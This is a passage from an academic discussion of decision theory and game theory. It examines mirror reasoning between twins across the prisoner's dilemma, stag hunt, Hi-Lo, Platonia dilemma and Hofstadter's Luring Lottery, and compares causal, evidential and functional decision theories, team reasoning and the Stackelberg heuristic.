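Schwarz describes a case in which a man's father is something like his twin. The man knows that having children would make his life miserable, but he has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended having no children, the man might well not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So the theory tells him to have children. A causal decision theorist would have none and live happily. The man is like an Alice who already knows that Bob has cooperated and still cooperates, though she would do better by defecting.

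These examples count against functional decision theory in general more than against cooperating with a twin. Evidential theorists also cooperate with twins who are similar enough, but they take the right-hand box, because once they have seen the bomb, paying the $100 is better news than taking the box with the bomb in it. Alice, by contrast, can't see what Bob has done. If he is an exact copy, cooperating leaves her worse off only compared with a case where she defects and he cooperates.

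Schwarz says that whether functional decision theorists do better than causal theorists depends on how we measure success. Causal theorists do better if we compare people who face the same choice in the same circumstances, which they think is the right comparison. Functional theorists often do better if we also count how a person's disposition affects the choices she gets to face. Yudkowsky and Soares say they know of no fair problem in which a rival theory does better than theirs, where a fair problem is roughly one whose outcome depends only on what the agent does. A causal theorist will say that the twin dilemma isn't fair, because its outcome also depends on Bob, whom Alice can't affect. So comparing results leads to much the same standoff that Lewis reached over Newcomb's problem.

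Schwarz would rather get cooperation by building causal decision theorists who care about each other. In his version of the dilemma, two clones serve one year each if both stay silent and five years each if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten years. He says that silence becomes the dominant option for a clone who cares equally about both sentences. With these numbers, silence is better only if the other clone is also silent. If the other confesses, the sentences total ten years either way. But caring about each other changes the payoffs, as with Binmore's genetic twins, so the proposal doesn't show what two selfish clones should do.

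### Agents that learn from their own behaviour

Meulemans and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, approach twins through the theory of learning agents. That theory usually treats an agent as separate from the world it predicts. Here the agent is part of the universe it models, so it has beliefs about its own behaviour as well as everyone else's. What it knows about its own policy affects its predictions about agents like it, so it can anticipate what a similar agent will do in a new situation by considering what it plans to do itself.

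From this they develop a family of solution concepts called embedded equilibria, which can justify cooperation in the twin prisoner's dilemma. They are interested in AI agents that share a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to many tasks, and suggest that knowing they are similar could help many of these agents coordinate with little communication. Such agents would often have different instructions and information, so they would be less alike than two runs of one program.

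The approach may avoid some of the problems with functional decision theory. An agent that is still uncertain about its own policy can treat a plan as information about itself, without supposing that a function returns a value it doesn't return. It can also estimate how well its own behaviour predicts another agent's without settling whether the two run the same algorithm. But the coupling of beliefs is an assumption about how such agents predict one another. A causal decision theorist can accept every prediction they make, and she will still deny that the predictive link between Alice's cooperation and Bob's gives Alice a reason to cooperate.

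## Stag hunts and other games where both players want to match

Causal decision theorists reject cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma because Alice gets 1 more by defecting, whatever Bob does. They can't use this argument in the stag hunt. If Bob hunts stag, Alice gets 5 by hunting stag and 4 by hunting hare. If he hunts hare, she gets 0 by hunting stag and 2 by hunting hare, so neither act dominates. If the mirror argument persuades both twins to hunt stag, they reach an equilibrium.

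### What is left to object to

Several other objections, like the one from dominance, don't apply to the stag hunt. If Alice expects Bob to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, she can get 3 instead of 2 by defecting, but if she expects him to hunt stag, switching to hare would lower her payoff from 5 to 4. Binmore's imagined book of advice could therefore tell everyone to hunt stag without giving anyone a reason to disobey it. His demand for independent choices also matters less, because two players who choose independently can both hunt stag. Evaluating the choice to hunt stag doesn't require dividing by zero either, since nobody has shown that rational players never make that choice.

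In *Cooperation, psychological game theory, and limitations of rationality in social interaction*, the psychologist Colman (2003) argues that standard game theory can't explain how people coordinate, even when it seems obvious what they should do. In a commentary published with the article, the economist Maarten Janssen argues that to explain why people cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, we have to give up the assumption that they are individually rational, because defecting is each player's dominant act. To explain coordination, he says, we only have to add something to that assumption.

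Defenders of the mirror argument have to explain why Alice should expect Bob to hunt stag. In the prisoner's dilemma, she needed to think that Bob's choice would vary with hers. In the stag hunt, she needs only to think that he will probably hunt stag, whether or not his choice depends on hers. Knowing that they will choose alike doesn't tell her this, because twins who both hunt hare also choose alike. Bob has a good reason to hunt stag only if he expects Alice to, and she is in the same position. Critics can therefore accept that the twins will match, and that both would be better off with the stag, and still deny that rationality alone gives Alice grounds to expect Bob to hunt it.

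### How likely Bob has to be to hunt stag

If Alice's choice gives her no evidence about Bob's, she should hunt stag only if she is more than two-thirds confident that he will. At even odds, her expected payoff is 2.5 from stag and 3 from hare. Game theorists call the hare equilibrium risk-dominant, because hare is the better choice for a player who is unsure what the other will do. The stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant, because it gives both players a higher payoff.

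Evidential decision theorists use a different threshold. Suppose Bob matches Alice with probability *q*, whichever act she chooses. Stag is then worth 5*q* and hare is worth 2*q* + 4(1 − *q*), or 4 − 2*q*, so stag is better when *q* is above 4/7, or about 57%. In the prisoner's dilemma, *q* had to be above 75%.

We can derive both stag hunt thresholds from one formula. Let *a* be the probability that Bob hunts stag if Alice does, and *b* the probability that he hunts stag if she hunts hare. Stag has the higher evidential value when 5*a* > 2 + 2*b*. If her choice gives no evidence about his, *a* equals *b*, and both must be above 2/3. If he is equally likely to match either act, *b* is 1 − *a*, and *a* must be above 4/7. If he is certain to hunt hare whenever she does, *b* is 0, and *a* only has to be above 2/5.

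Even strangers might reach 4/7. Joachim Krueger, a psychologist who also commented on Colman's article, points out that most people, by definition, choose the more popular option. Two people are therefore more likely to choose alike than to differ, unless exactly half the population chooses each option. A player who doesn't know which option is more popular can treat her own choice as a clue.

Suppose Alice considers every possible proportion of stag hunters equally likely, and regards herself as a typical member of the population. Before she chooses, she thinks there is a 1/2 chance that Bob will hunt stag. By Laplace's rule of succession, the chance is 2/3 given that she hunts stag and 1/3 given that she hunts hare, so *q* is 2/3. The evidential value of stag is about 3.33 and that of hare about 2.67, so the evidential theory recommends stag. A causal decision theorist uses the 1/2 and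 hunts hare. The two theories can therefore disagree about the stag hunt even when the players are strangers. In the prisoner's dilemma, a *q* of 2/3 would be too low for cooperation, and both theories would recommend defecting.

This calculation treats Alice's choice as a random sample from the population. That is questionable because, as in the tickle defence, noticing her own inclination may already have given her most of the evidence her choice would provide.

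Functional decision theorists recommend stag to two copies, since their shared procedure yields 5 if it outputs "stag" and 2 if it outputs "hare". If Bob uses Alice's procedure only with probability *s*, the recommendation also depends on what he would do otherwise. If he would otherwise hunt hare, stag is worth 5*s* and hare is worth 2, so stag is better only when *s* is above 2/5. If he would otherwise be equally likely to hunt either, *s* only has to be above 1/7. When *s* is exactly 1/7, the overall chance of a match is 4/7, the same as the evidential threshold.

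### Causal deliberators who reason alike

Now suppose that Alice and Bob are copies and both are causal decision theorists. Alice knows that Bob deliberates exactly as she does, so she must give the same probability to his hunting stag as to her own. The table shows how she evaluates the two acts at different probabilities.

| Chance that each twin hunts stag | Causal value of stag | Causal value of hare |
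|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| 0.7 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| 2/3 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.2 |

If she starts out undecided, with a 0.5 probability of hunting stag, hare's expected payoff is higher by 0.5, so she leans towards hare. She knows that Bob now leans towards hare too, which makes stag look even worse, so they both lean further. By the time they are both at 0.3, hare is ahead by 1.1. They end up correctly certain that they will both hunt hare.

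Knowing that they reason alike didn't help them. It guaranteed that they would match, but it also meant that each step one took towards hare gave the other more reason to choose hare. In Death in Damascus, revising your probabilities brought you back to the point where both acts looked equally good. Here that point is a probability of 2/3, and revising moves you further away from it on either side.

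Causal deliberators don't always end up hunting hare. Twins who started with a 0.7 probability of stag would move towards stag and get 5 each. If hunting stag together paid 7 instead of 5, twins who started at even odds would also both hunt it, because stag would be better at any probability above 2/5. Causal decision theory doesn't specify a starting point, so its advice depends on the twins' initial beliefs.

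This affects the argument about who ends up richer. When defectors were poorer than cooperators, causal theorists replied that each cooperator would have got 1 more by defecting. They can't say this about twins who hunt stag, since each would have got 1 less by hunting hare. They have to accept that both the stag hunters and the hare hunters chose correctly given their beliefs. A causal deliberator might wish she had started at 0.7, but that wish gives her no evidence about what Bob will do.

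Binmore describes a similar trap for whole populations. When people gradually adopt whichever act is doing better, a population in which fewer than two-thirds hunt stag drifts towards hunting hare. He concludes that evolution has difficulty moving from the worse equilibrium to the better one, because many more starting points lead to the worse one.

### Whether the twins could just agree

Binmore considers whether talking would help. Suppose the players have been hunting hare, and Alice tells Bob that she will hunt stag from now on. Persuading him gets her 5 instead of 0 if she means it, and 4 instead of 2 if she secretly plans to hunt hare. She would say the same thing in either case, so Bob learns nothing about her plan. Robert Aumann made this argument in 1990, against the view that an agreement to play an equilibrium enforces itself.

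Binmore concludes that people need a good reason to trust one another, not that trust is irrational. He doubts that drivers in Naples would start trusting one another to obey traffic signals just because someone in authority said they should.

Aumann's argument depends on a hare hunter gaining when the other player hunts stag. If a hare hunter got 2 whatever the other player did, Alice would gain nothing by misleading Bob, and he could reasonably believe her. Games with the same two equilibria can therefore differ in how far the players can rely on each other's statements.

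Aumann's argument might seem to fail when the players know they are identical. If Alice plans to promise stag and hunt hare, Bob plans the same trick, so they get 2 each and neither can get the 4 that made the trick attractive. Evidential and functional decision theorists will see no point in deceiving a twin who is certain to make the same choice.

But this doesn't make the promise informative. Twins who are going to hunt stag will both promise to hunt stag, but twins who are going to hunt hare may make the same promise. Alice could also have worked out what Bob would say without hearing him say it. Aumann is therefore still right that the words prove nothing. But since Bob is her twin, Alice has good evidence that he intends to keep his promise if she finds that she intends to keep hers.

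A causal deliberator can't start by inferring Bob's plan from her own, because she hasn't settled on one yet. If an exchange of promises leaves her thinking Bob is equally likely to hunt stag or hare, she will still drift towards hare. Talking could also make the twins less alike. If only Alice speaks, she makes a promise and Bob hears one, so even two copies of a program would have different inputs.

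### Harsanyi and Selten's two rankings

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten wanted a theory that would select one equilibrium in every game. In their 1988 version, as Colman explains, payoff dominance came first, and risk dominance was used only when payoff dominance didn't settle the choice. Rational players would therefore hunt stag. In 1995 Harsanyi published a new theory that dropped payoff dominance and relied on risk dominance, which makes hare the solution.

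Risk dominance compares what a player loses by each way of being wrong about the other. If Alice hunts stag and Bob hunts hare, she gets 0 when she could have had 2. If she hunts hare and he hunts stag, she gets 4 when she could have had 5. She loses twice as much by wrongly expecting stag as by wrongly expecting hare, so hare is the safer choice. Colman gives a simpler definition that compares the worst payoff from each act. It also favours hare, whose worst payoff is 2, compared with 0 for stag.

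Both tests concern the risk of a mismatch, and two working copies with the same input don't run that risk. A defender of the mirror argument could accept Harsanyi's later ranking for strangers and still prefer the 1988 ranking for twins. If Bob is certain to do whatever Alice does, hare's only advantage is in a case that can't happen, where they choose differently. A causal theorist will answer that Alice still has to form a belief about what Bob will do. If she starts by giving even odds to Bob choosing stag or hare, she will settle on the risk-dominant equilibrium even though she never expected a mismatch.

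### The Hi-Lo game

We can remove the conflict between safety and reward by changing the payoffs. In the Hi-Lo game, both players win more by matching on H than by matching on L, and a mismatch gives them nothing. Colman uses these payoffs:

| | Bob chooses H | Bob chooses L |
|---|---|---|
| Alice chooses H | 6, 6 | 0, 0 |
| Alice chooses L | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

H is payoff-dominant. It is also the better bet if Bob is equally likely to choose H or L, because H is then worth an average of 3 to Alice and L is worth 1.5. Alice and Bob want exactly the same thing, and neither could gain by deceiving the other. Almost anyone would choose H, but according to Colman, standard game theory can't explain why a rational player should.

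His argument extends one by the philosopher Margaret Gilbert. H is Alice's best act only if Bob is likely enough to choose it. She knows he is rational, but this means only that he will choose H if he has reason to expect her to. He can expect her to choose H only if she has a reason to, which is what she was trying to find out. It doesn't help that HH is better for both, because Bob can't bring about HH by himself. Colman notes that Robert Sugden, Martin Hollis and others have reached the same conclusion.

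According to Sugden's *Rational Choice* (1991), economists usually want their theory to be determinate, meaning that once we know everything about a person's desires and beliefs, only one act is rational, unless she is indifferent. They also tend to follow David Hume in treating reason as a means of achieving ends that reason itself doesn't supply. Sugden argues that Hume's view doesn't imply determinacy. A further problem in Hi-Lo is that Alice's beliefs about Bob aren't given in advance. She has to derive them from his rationality while he tries to derive his from hers. Sugden asks whether a player can coherently treat her opponent's acts like uncertain events in nature while recognising that he is rational in the same way as she is.

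*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* raises the same puzzle about the two friends who each have to pick a party. Party B is the worse one, and each of you should go there only if you are more than 60% confident that the other will. You could be confident that your friend is confident that you are confident, and so on, without contradicting yourself. The textbook asks how anyone could rationally come to hold these beliefs, and it identifies nothing in your evidence that rules them out.

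### Attempts to justify choosing H

The simplest argument for H is that its best payoff is higher than L's, 6 rather than 3, and its worst payoff is no lower. Colman shows that this can't be a general principle. Suppose Bob gets 7 instead of 0 when Alice chooses H and he chooses L, and all other payoffs stay the same. L is now dominant for him, so Alice should expect him to choose it and should choose L herself. But her payoffs haven't changed, so by this argument she should still choose H.

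The economist Herbert Gintis, also commenting on the article, prefers to assume that Alice knows nothing about Bob. She should then treat his two acts as equally likely, which gives H the higher expected payoff. Colman objects that treating the acts as equally likely leads to a contradiction. If even odds give Alice a reason to choose H, they give Bob the same reason, and she should then be certain that he will choose H.

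This may not be a serious problem. Alice can start from even odds and give them up once she has worked out what follows from them. The psychologists John Monterosso and George Ainslie defend this kind of reasoning in their comment. They think a rational person uses her own inclinations to predict what someone in the same situation will do, and then revises her inclinations in light of the prediction. In Hi-Lo, each round of revision supports H more strongly than the one before. But the causal twins reasoned the same way in the stag hunt and ended up choosing hare, so someone who justifies H in this way has no similar argument for stag.

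The philosopher Daniel Hausman suggests that Alice needn't assign an exact probability to Bob's choice. She might believe only that he is at least 50% likely to choose H, and that he believes the same about her. She can then infer that he is certain to choose H. Colman rejects this kind of remedy as inadequate in *Beyond rationality* (2003), his reply to the commentators. It would be even harder to apply to the stag hunt, because Alice would have to start by believing that Bob was more than two-thirds likely to hunt stag, and ignorance gives her no reason to believe that.

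Weirich proposes that rational people prepare for such games. If Alice foresees that she may play Hi-Lo, she can train herself to choose H and let others know that she has. Bob then expects H from her, so he chooses it too. This seems sensible for games with strangers, but it doesn't help players who had no chance to prepare. It is also harder to use in a stag hunt, where Alice would like Bob to believe that she always hunts stag even if she doesn't.

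Janssen tries to justify playing H in Hi-Lo without any preparation by the players. Each player forms a plan for both of them, including what each expects the other to do. A plan is acceptable if each player's act is the best one given those expectations, and the players must choose the acceptable plan that is best for both. This gives H in Hi-Lo and stag in the stag hunt, where the plan already includes each player's belief that the other will hunt stag. Janssen assumes that players choose the best plan, and critics of the mirror argument will ask why individual rationality requires them to.

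A player who accepts the mirror argument avoids the regress. If Bob is certain to match her, H is worth 6 to Alice and L is worth 3. H is better under the evidential theory at any positive value of *q*, since 6*q* is more than 3*q*. Krueger says that players who expect others to choose as they do will handle such games easily, with no need for a new theory of rationality. Anatol Rapoport's comment presents the same attitude as an alternative to the assumption that players decide independently. His sample player reasons that the others will decide as she does, because she has no reason to suppose that they think differently. Rapoport says this "dethrones the Nash equilibrium" as a condition of rational choice. That is true in the prisoner's dilemma, but not in Hi-Lo or the stag hunt.

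Davis's defence needed the principle that the correct theory of rationality is the one whose advice serves both players better. This seemed arbitrary in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player could do better by disobeying that advice. In Hi-Lo, neither player can do better by disobeying it if the other follows it. The mirror argument still needs the additional principle there, but the principle is much easier to accept.

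### Team reasoning

Gilbert, Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed a different answer, called team reasoning. Alice asks what she and Bob should do together, instead of what she should do given what Bob is likely to do. In Colman's account, a team reasoner finds the combination of acts that gives the group the highest total payoff and, if there is only one such combination, does her part in it. In Hi-Lo, HH gives the highest total, 12. In the stag hunt, both hunting stag gives 10, and every other combination gives 4. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives the highest total. So team reasoning supports the mirror argument's conclusion in all three games.

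Team reasoning differs from caring about the other player. If Alice and Bob each care only about the total, the payoffs in Hi-Lo become 12, 6 and 0. Alice still wants to match Bob and still doesn't know what he will choose, so selfishness isn't the cause of the problem. In the stag hunt, caring about the total removes the risk of hunting stag. Stag then gives 10 if Bob hunts stag and 4 if he hunts hare, while hare gives 4 whatever he does, so stag is never worse.

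Team reasoning also differs from mirror reasoning, although both lead Alice to compare outcomes for the pair. When Alice uses mirror reasoning, she relies on Bob's likeness to her and looks for the choice that is best for her if he matches it. A team reasoner doesn't need to resemble her partner, and their parts in the best combination can differ. But she needs to consider whether her partner is a team reasoner too, and Bacharach's version allows for the chance that some players aren't.

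Suppose each player is a team reasoner with probability *t*, independently of the other, and otherwise hunts hare. If team reasoners hunt stag, the expected total is 4 + 6*t*², compared with 4 if they hunt hare, so stag is better for the team at any positive *t*. But Alice's own expected payoff is 5*t* from hunting stag and 2 + 2*t* from hunting hare, so stag is better for her only if *t* is above two-thirds. When *t* is one-half, Alice accepts an expected payoff of 2.5 instead of 3 if she follows team reasoning.

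Someone who thinks that rationality means serving one's own ends will ask why she should accept this. The philosopher Susan Hurley replies that serving one's own ends doesn't require the individual to be the unit that acts. Alice may see that a group she belongs to can achieve results she prefers to anything she could achieve alone, and that acting separately would interfere with this. Hurley doesn't think the group needs preferences of its own. She also thinks joint action explains why people find only some apparently evidential reasoning attractive. They are drawn to taking one box in Newcomb's problem because they can see themselves and the predictor as acting together. They aren't drawn to giving up smoking because of what it would indicate about their genes, since they can't act together with a gene. Hurley leaves open when Alice should act as part of a group, and says that theories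 of rationality still have to answer this question.

Other commentators question the group's payoff. The psychologist Marco Perugini considers coordination games in which both players do better at H, but one gains far more than the other. The disadvantaged player may prefer L out of fairness, and may expect the other to do so too, yet team reasoning still recommends H. Perugini adds that we could invent fairness reasoning, altruistic reasoning and so on, with no rule for choosing among them. Colman accepts that his approach has this indeterminacy and thinks it unavoidable. He also grants that combining individual preferences into a group preference is problematic. One reason is that utility scales have no fixed unit. We could multiply all of Bob's payoffs by ten without changing what he prefers, but this would change the players' combined payoffs. None of this affects Hi-Lo or the stag hunt,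 where both players rank the same outcome first.

Gintis gives an example in which the group's best outcome looks reckless. Two people each choose a whole number from 1 to 10. If they choose the same number, each wins that many dollars, and if they don't, each loses the larger of the two numbers in dollars. A team reasoner chooses 10. But if the other person is equally likely to choose any number, choosing 10 loses $8 on average, while choosing 2 or 3 loses only $5.20. Gintis supposes that ignorant players will first narrow their options to 2 and 3 and then compare those. (He names 2 as the final choice, but by his own comparison 3 does better against someone equally likely to choose either.)

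This objection works well against team reasoning between strangers, but less well against mirror reasoning between twins. Suppose Alice's partner matches her with probability *q* and is otherwise equally likely to choose any of the other nine numbers. Choosing 10 then has the highest evidential value when *q* is above 8/17, or about 47%. An exact copy of Alice would easily meet that condition, and each player would win $10.

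In another game, exact copies do better than team reasoners. Two players win 5 each if they both say heads or both say tails, and nothing otherwise. No combination is uniquely best, so team reasoning as Colman describes it doesn't settle which to say. Two copies with the same input will give the same answer and win. People usually solve the problem by choosing whichever answer stands out. In an informal experiment by the economist Thomas Schelling, 86% said heads, and a later study in England found 87%. Two people drawn at random from either group would match about three-quarters of the time. Gilbert originally made her argument about such cases. She thinks that even if both players know that heads stands out, this gives neither of them a reason to say it unless the other is going to.

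### The Stackelberg heuristic

Colman and Bacharach's alternative keeps the focus on the individual player. It is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied markets in which one firm moves first and another responds. As Colman describes it, Alice imagines that Bob can anticipate her choice and will make his best reply to it, and she picks the act that would then give her the highest payoff. She chooses H, because Bob would reply to H with H, giving her 6, and to L with L, giving her 3. In the stag hunt she chooses stag, because Bob would match either choice and she would get 5 from stag but only 2 from hare.

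The heuristic applies only if the two players' choices form an equilibrium. Colman and Bacharach proved that if all players rank a game's equilibria in the same order, any solution it gives is the payoff-dominant one. The heuristic gives no solution in Colman's altered version of Hi-Lo, where L is dominant for Bob. Alice would choose L, expecting Bob to reply with L, but Bob would choose H, expecting Alice to reply with H. They would both get 0, and this outcome isn't an equilibrium.

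Colman regards Stackelberg reasoning as a form of evidential reasoning, because a player evaluates each act by assuming that she performs it. Krueger objects that Stackelberg reasoning leads to defection in the prisoner's dilemma. Alice expects Bob to make his best reply rather than copy her, and his best reply to either act is to defect, so she would get 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. The table compares what two copies would do under each way of reasoning.

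| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Hi-Lo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror reasoning | Cooperate | Stag | H |
| Team reasoning | Cooperate | Stag | H |
| Stackelberg heuristic | Defect | Stag | H |
| Causal deliberation from even odds | Defect | Hare | H |

A critic of the mirror argument who still wants to recommend stag might therefore adopt the Stackelberg heuristic, which never recommends leaving an equilibrium. But the heuristic is hard to justify as a principle of rationality. Bob can't anticipate Alice's choice and respond to it, and if he could, they would be playing a different game. Weirich objects that the heuristic recommends acts because they are good news, not because they have good effects. Alice at least has a reason to expect Bob's choice to match hers if he is her twin, but if he is a stranger, she would only be pretending that it will.

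The economist Hans Haller objects that Stackelberg reasoning can lead to bad results in other games. Suppose two firms with no costs each decide how much to produce, and the price is 12 minus their total output. In the usual equilibrium, each produces 4 and makes a profit of 16. A firm using Stackelberg reasoning would produce 6, expecting the other to reply with 3. If both do this, the price falls to 0 and neither makes a profit. Colman's restriction to equilibria rules out this outcome, because either firm would gain by producing less. Firms that used mirror reasoning would each produce 3, keeping the price at 6, and make a profit of 18.

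Gintis doubts that people use the heuristic at all. He thinks that if they did, they would fail to coordinate in games where each player prefers a different equilibrium, because each would choose the act that leads to their own favourite. Colman can again reply that the heuristic doesn't apply to these games, but he would then have to explain why players would use it in some games and not others.

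The main evidence is an experiment Colman reports, in which he and J. A. Stirk had 100 people play 12 symmetric games with two acts each. The heuristic gave a solution in nine of the games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, and 78% to 98% of players' choices in those games agreed with it. In the other three games, players showed no significant preference for either act. Gintis points out that six of the nine games can be solved by dominance. In the remaining three, he says, players who treated the other's acts as equally likely would also have chosen what the heuristic recommends. A stag hunt with payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 0 would separate the two explanations, because players who assumed even odds would hunt hare.

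## Games where identical choices harm both players

In the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, twins do well if both choose the right act. If the mirror argument is a general principle of rational choice, it should also lead to sensible choices in games where the players lose by choosing alike.

### Twins who win only by differing

Suppose Alice and Bob, in separate rooms, each press button A or button B. Each wins 1 if they press different buttons and nothing if they press the same one. Tohmé and Viglizzo (2018) use this example in *Superrational types*, where they call an act superrationally justifiable if no player would get more from everyone choosing some other act. Both buttons qualify, because both players get 0 whether they both press A or both press B. In the two Nash equilibria, the players press different buttons and win 1 each. Both players therefore do better in the Nash equilibria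 than in the superrational outcomes, the reverse of the prisoner's dilemma.

Two copies of a deterministic program with the same input will always press the same button, so they will never win. More reasoning about each other won't help, because both copies will reach the same conclusion.

The players can do better by tossing coins. If each independently presses A with probability *p*, they make different choices with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is highest when *p* is 1/2, so with fair coins they win half the time. Both players tossing fair coins is also a Nash equilibrium, since neither can improve her chances while the other is tossing one.

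If Bob matches Alice with probability *q*, pressing either button has an evidential value of 1 − *q*. For exact copies that value is 0, while tossing the coin is worth 1/2. Functional decision theorists also recommend the coin, since they suppose that the shared procedure tells both players to toss. A causal deliberator who thinks Bob is equally likely to press either button values A, B and the coin at 1/2 each, so she has no reason to prefer the coin. If she and her copy then press the same button, they win nothing.

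Copies don't need to flip a coin if something distinguishes their situations. If Alice's door has a 1 on it and Bob's has a 2, a program that presses A in room 1 and B in room 2 always wins. But Alice has to choose the whole plan at once, because the right button in room 1 depends on what the program does in room 2. The opposite plan would work equally well, but two copies choosing between whole plans will choose the same one. Yudkowsky and Soares's equation has a separate node for each input, so functional decision theorists need to add something to it to get this result.

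### The Platonia dilemma

Hofstadter invented a game in which twenty players all win nothing if they make the same choice. An oil trillionaire writes to twenty leading rational thinkers, each of whom may send him a telegram within 48 hours. If exactly one telegram arrives, its sender wins $1 billion. Otherwise, nobody wins. The players can't contact one another, and the winner can't share the prize.

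Nobody wins if they all send a telegram or if they all stay out. Hofstadter's solution is for each player to roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if one particular number comes up. The chance that exactly one person sends is then

20 × (1/20) × (19/20)¹⁹ ≈ 0.38

There is also a 36% chance that nobody sends and a 26% chance that two or more do. Each player has about a 1.9% chance of winning, worth nearly $19 million on average. With *N* players, the best shared probability of sending is 1/*N*, and the chance of success falls towards 37% as *N* grows.

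A standard player would send a telegram for certain. Sending weakly dominates staying out, because it wins the billion if nobody else sends and doesn't change the player's payoff otherwise. If all twenty players reason like this, they all get nothing. Tohmé and Viglizzo point out that any outcome in which at least one person sends is an equilibrium. This includes the better outcomes in which exactly one person sends, since none of the others could win by sending too. But all twenty have received the same letter, which gives them no way to pick the sender.

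Rolling the die isn't an equilibrium. If the other nineteen all roll, a player who sends a telegram without rolling raises her chance of winning from 1.9% to 38%. The chance that somebody wins stays at 38%, but she is now the only player who can win.

### The Luring Lottery

In June 1983, Hofstadter also ran a real game of this kind, the Luring Lottery, in *Scientific American*. Anyone could enter as many times as they liked by writing their number of entries on a postcard. The magazine would draw one entry at random and pay the winner $1,000,000 divided by the total number of entries.

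He guessed that about 10,000 readers would think seriously about it. If each of them simulated a 6,667-sided die and sent a single entry only if the right number came up, one or two postcards would probably arrive, and the expected prize would be nearly $520,000. The die has fewer sides than there are players because a second entry only halves the prize, so some risk of extra entries is acceptable. Even so, there would be a 22% chance that nobody entered. The result also depends on his guess. If 100,000 people had rolled the same die, about 15 entries would have arrived, and the prize would have been around $70,000.

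More than 2,000 people replied. Of these, 1,133 asked for one entry, 33 asked for a million, and 14 asked for a googolplex (1 followed by a googol of zeros, where a googol is 1 followed by 100 zeros). Some readers used definitions from mathematical logic to describe numbers so large that Hofstadter couldn't tell which was the largest, and he never found out who had won. The prize was effectively zero.

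Many of the people who asked for one entry congratulated themselves on cooperating, but their entries alone would have reduced the prize to $883. Hofstadter thought the real cooperators were the readers who had rolled a die and, in most cases, did not enter. A few of these readers wrote to tell him what they had done.

He concluded that people wrongly think their own ideas are unique. The 14 who all thought of a googolplex seem to have been more alike than they realised. But the lottery doesn't show that readers followed standard game theory. If the other players have sent *M* entries in total, someone who sends *k* has an expected prize of $1,000,000 × *k*/(*k* + *M*)², which is highest when *k* equals *M*. A reader who expected a few thousand other entries and wrote down a googolplex gave up almost all the money she could have expected, presumably because she cared more about winning or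 about the joke.

### When twins should sometimes defect

The best shared strategy isn't always certain cooperation, even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose we raise the lone defector's payoff from 3 to 6 and leave the other payoffs alone. Defecting is still dominant, and both players still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. But if each cooperates with probability *p*, using separate dice, each can expect

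2*p*² + 6*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² = 1 + 4*p* − 3*p*²

This is highest when *p* is 2/3. Each player then expects 7/3, compared with 2 if both always cooperate.

Mixing is better whenever the lone defector gets more than 4, because a mismatch then gives the two players more in total than mutual cooperation does. In the original game, the lone defector gets only 3. Hofstadter left his readers to work out a version with a stronger temptation to defect.

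The twins gain from mixing only when they act differently, so their draws must be independent. If each cooperates with probability 2/3, they both cooperate four times in nine, differ four times in nine and both defect once in nine. If they used the same list of random numbers, they would always match and would average only 5/3, which is worse than always cooperating. This can easily happen with copies of a program, because computers often produce "random" numbers with a deterministic routine that starts from a number called a seed, and two copies with the same seed will make the same draws.

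### Whether to obey the draw

Suppose Alice adopts this strategy and her die comes up "cooperate". Her roll is independent of Bob's, so if he is following the strategy, he still cooperates with probability 2/3. Her expected payoff is 4/3 if she cooperates and 13/3 if she defects, so it is unclear why she should obey the die.

Hofstadter considers the same question about the Platonia dilemma, where a player who rolls badly might as well send a telegram. He answers that if she does, she never really decided to follow the die. He imagines a button that rolls the die and irrevocably acts on the result, but thinks superrational players could manage without it. His answer explains what it means to decide to follow the die, but it doesn't give a player who has seen a bad roll any reason not to send the telegram.

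Schwarz distinguishes two standards for plans. A plan is rationally choosable if choosing it would be rational when the options are whole plans. It is rationally implementable if the agent could rationally do what it prescribes each time she has to act. He finds that an attractive form of causal decision theory sometimes lets an agent choose a plan that she can't then rationally carry out. The dice strategy only has to be choosable when the players have Hofstadter's button, but it must also be implementable when they don't.

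A defender of the mirror argument can reply that Alice and Bob roll independent dice but reason the same way about whether to obey them. If she finds a good reason to ignore a "cooperate" draw, he will find the same one. The table shows what this implies in each game.

| Game and draw | Obey | Ignore it while others obey | Everyone with this draw ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to differ: "press A" | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
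| Dilemma with a payoff of 6: "cooperate" | 4/3 | 13/3 | 1 |
| Platonia: "stay out" | $0 | About $377 million on average | $0 |

In the first game, Alice is not tempted to disobey. In the dilemma, she should obey if Bob is certain to treat his draws as she treats hers, because 4/3 is more than 1. If he is only likely to do so, then under the evidential theory she should obey when the probability that he would treat a "cooperate" draw as she does is above 13/14, or about 93%.

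The evidential theory does badly in the Platonia dilemma. A player with a bad roll gets nothing if she stays out. If everyone else with a bad roll is certain to do what she does, she also gets nothing by sending, so she has no reason to prefer either act. But if there is any chance that the others will stay out while she sends, sending is better. So twenty evidential decision theorists who aren't quite certain that their choices will match would all send telegrams, unless they had the button.

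Functional decision theorists can recommend staying out after a bad roll, because they judge that response by its odds before anyone rolls. Staying out is then part of a strategy that gives each player a 1.9% chance of a billion dollars, while sending after every roll gives her no chance. They take the box with the bomb in it for the same reason, so anyone who thought that was a mistake can make the same objection here.

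### What counts as the same choice

To use the mirror argument, Alice has to know which of Bob's acts is the same as hers. For example, two drivers might approach each other on a narrow east-west road. If both swerve to their own left, they pass safely, but if both swerve north, they crash. Swerving left is the same act for both drivers when described relative to the driver, but not when described by compass direction, because one goes north and the other south.

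If we swap the names of Bob's A and B buttons, the game in which the twins win by differing becomes one in which they win by matching. The same button presses still win, but the winning buttons now have the same name. The payoff table is symmetric with either set of names, so we can't use it to choose between them.

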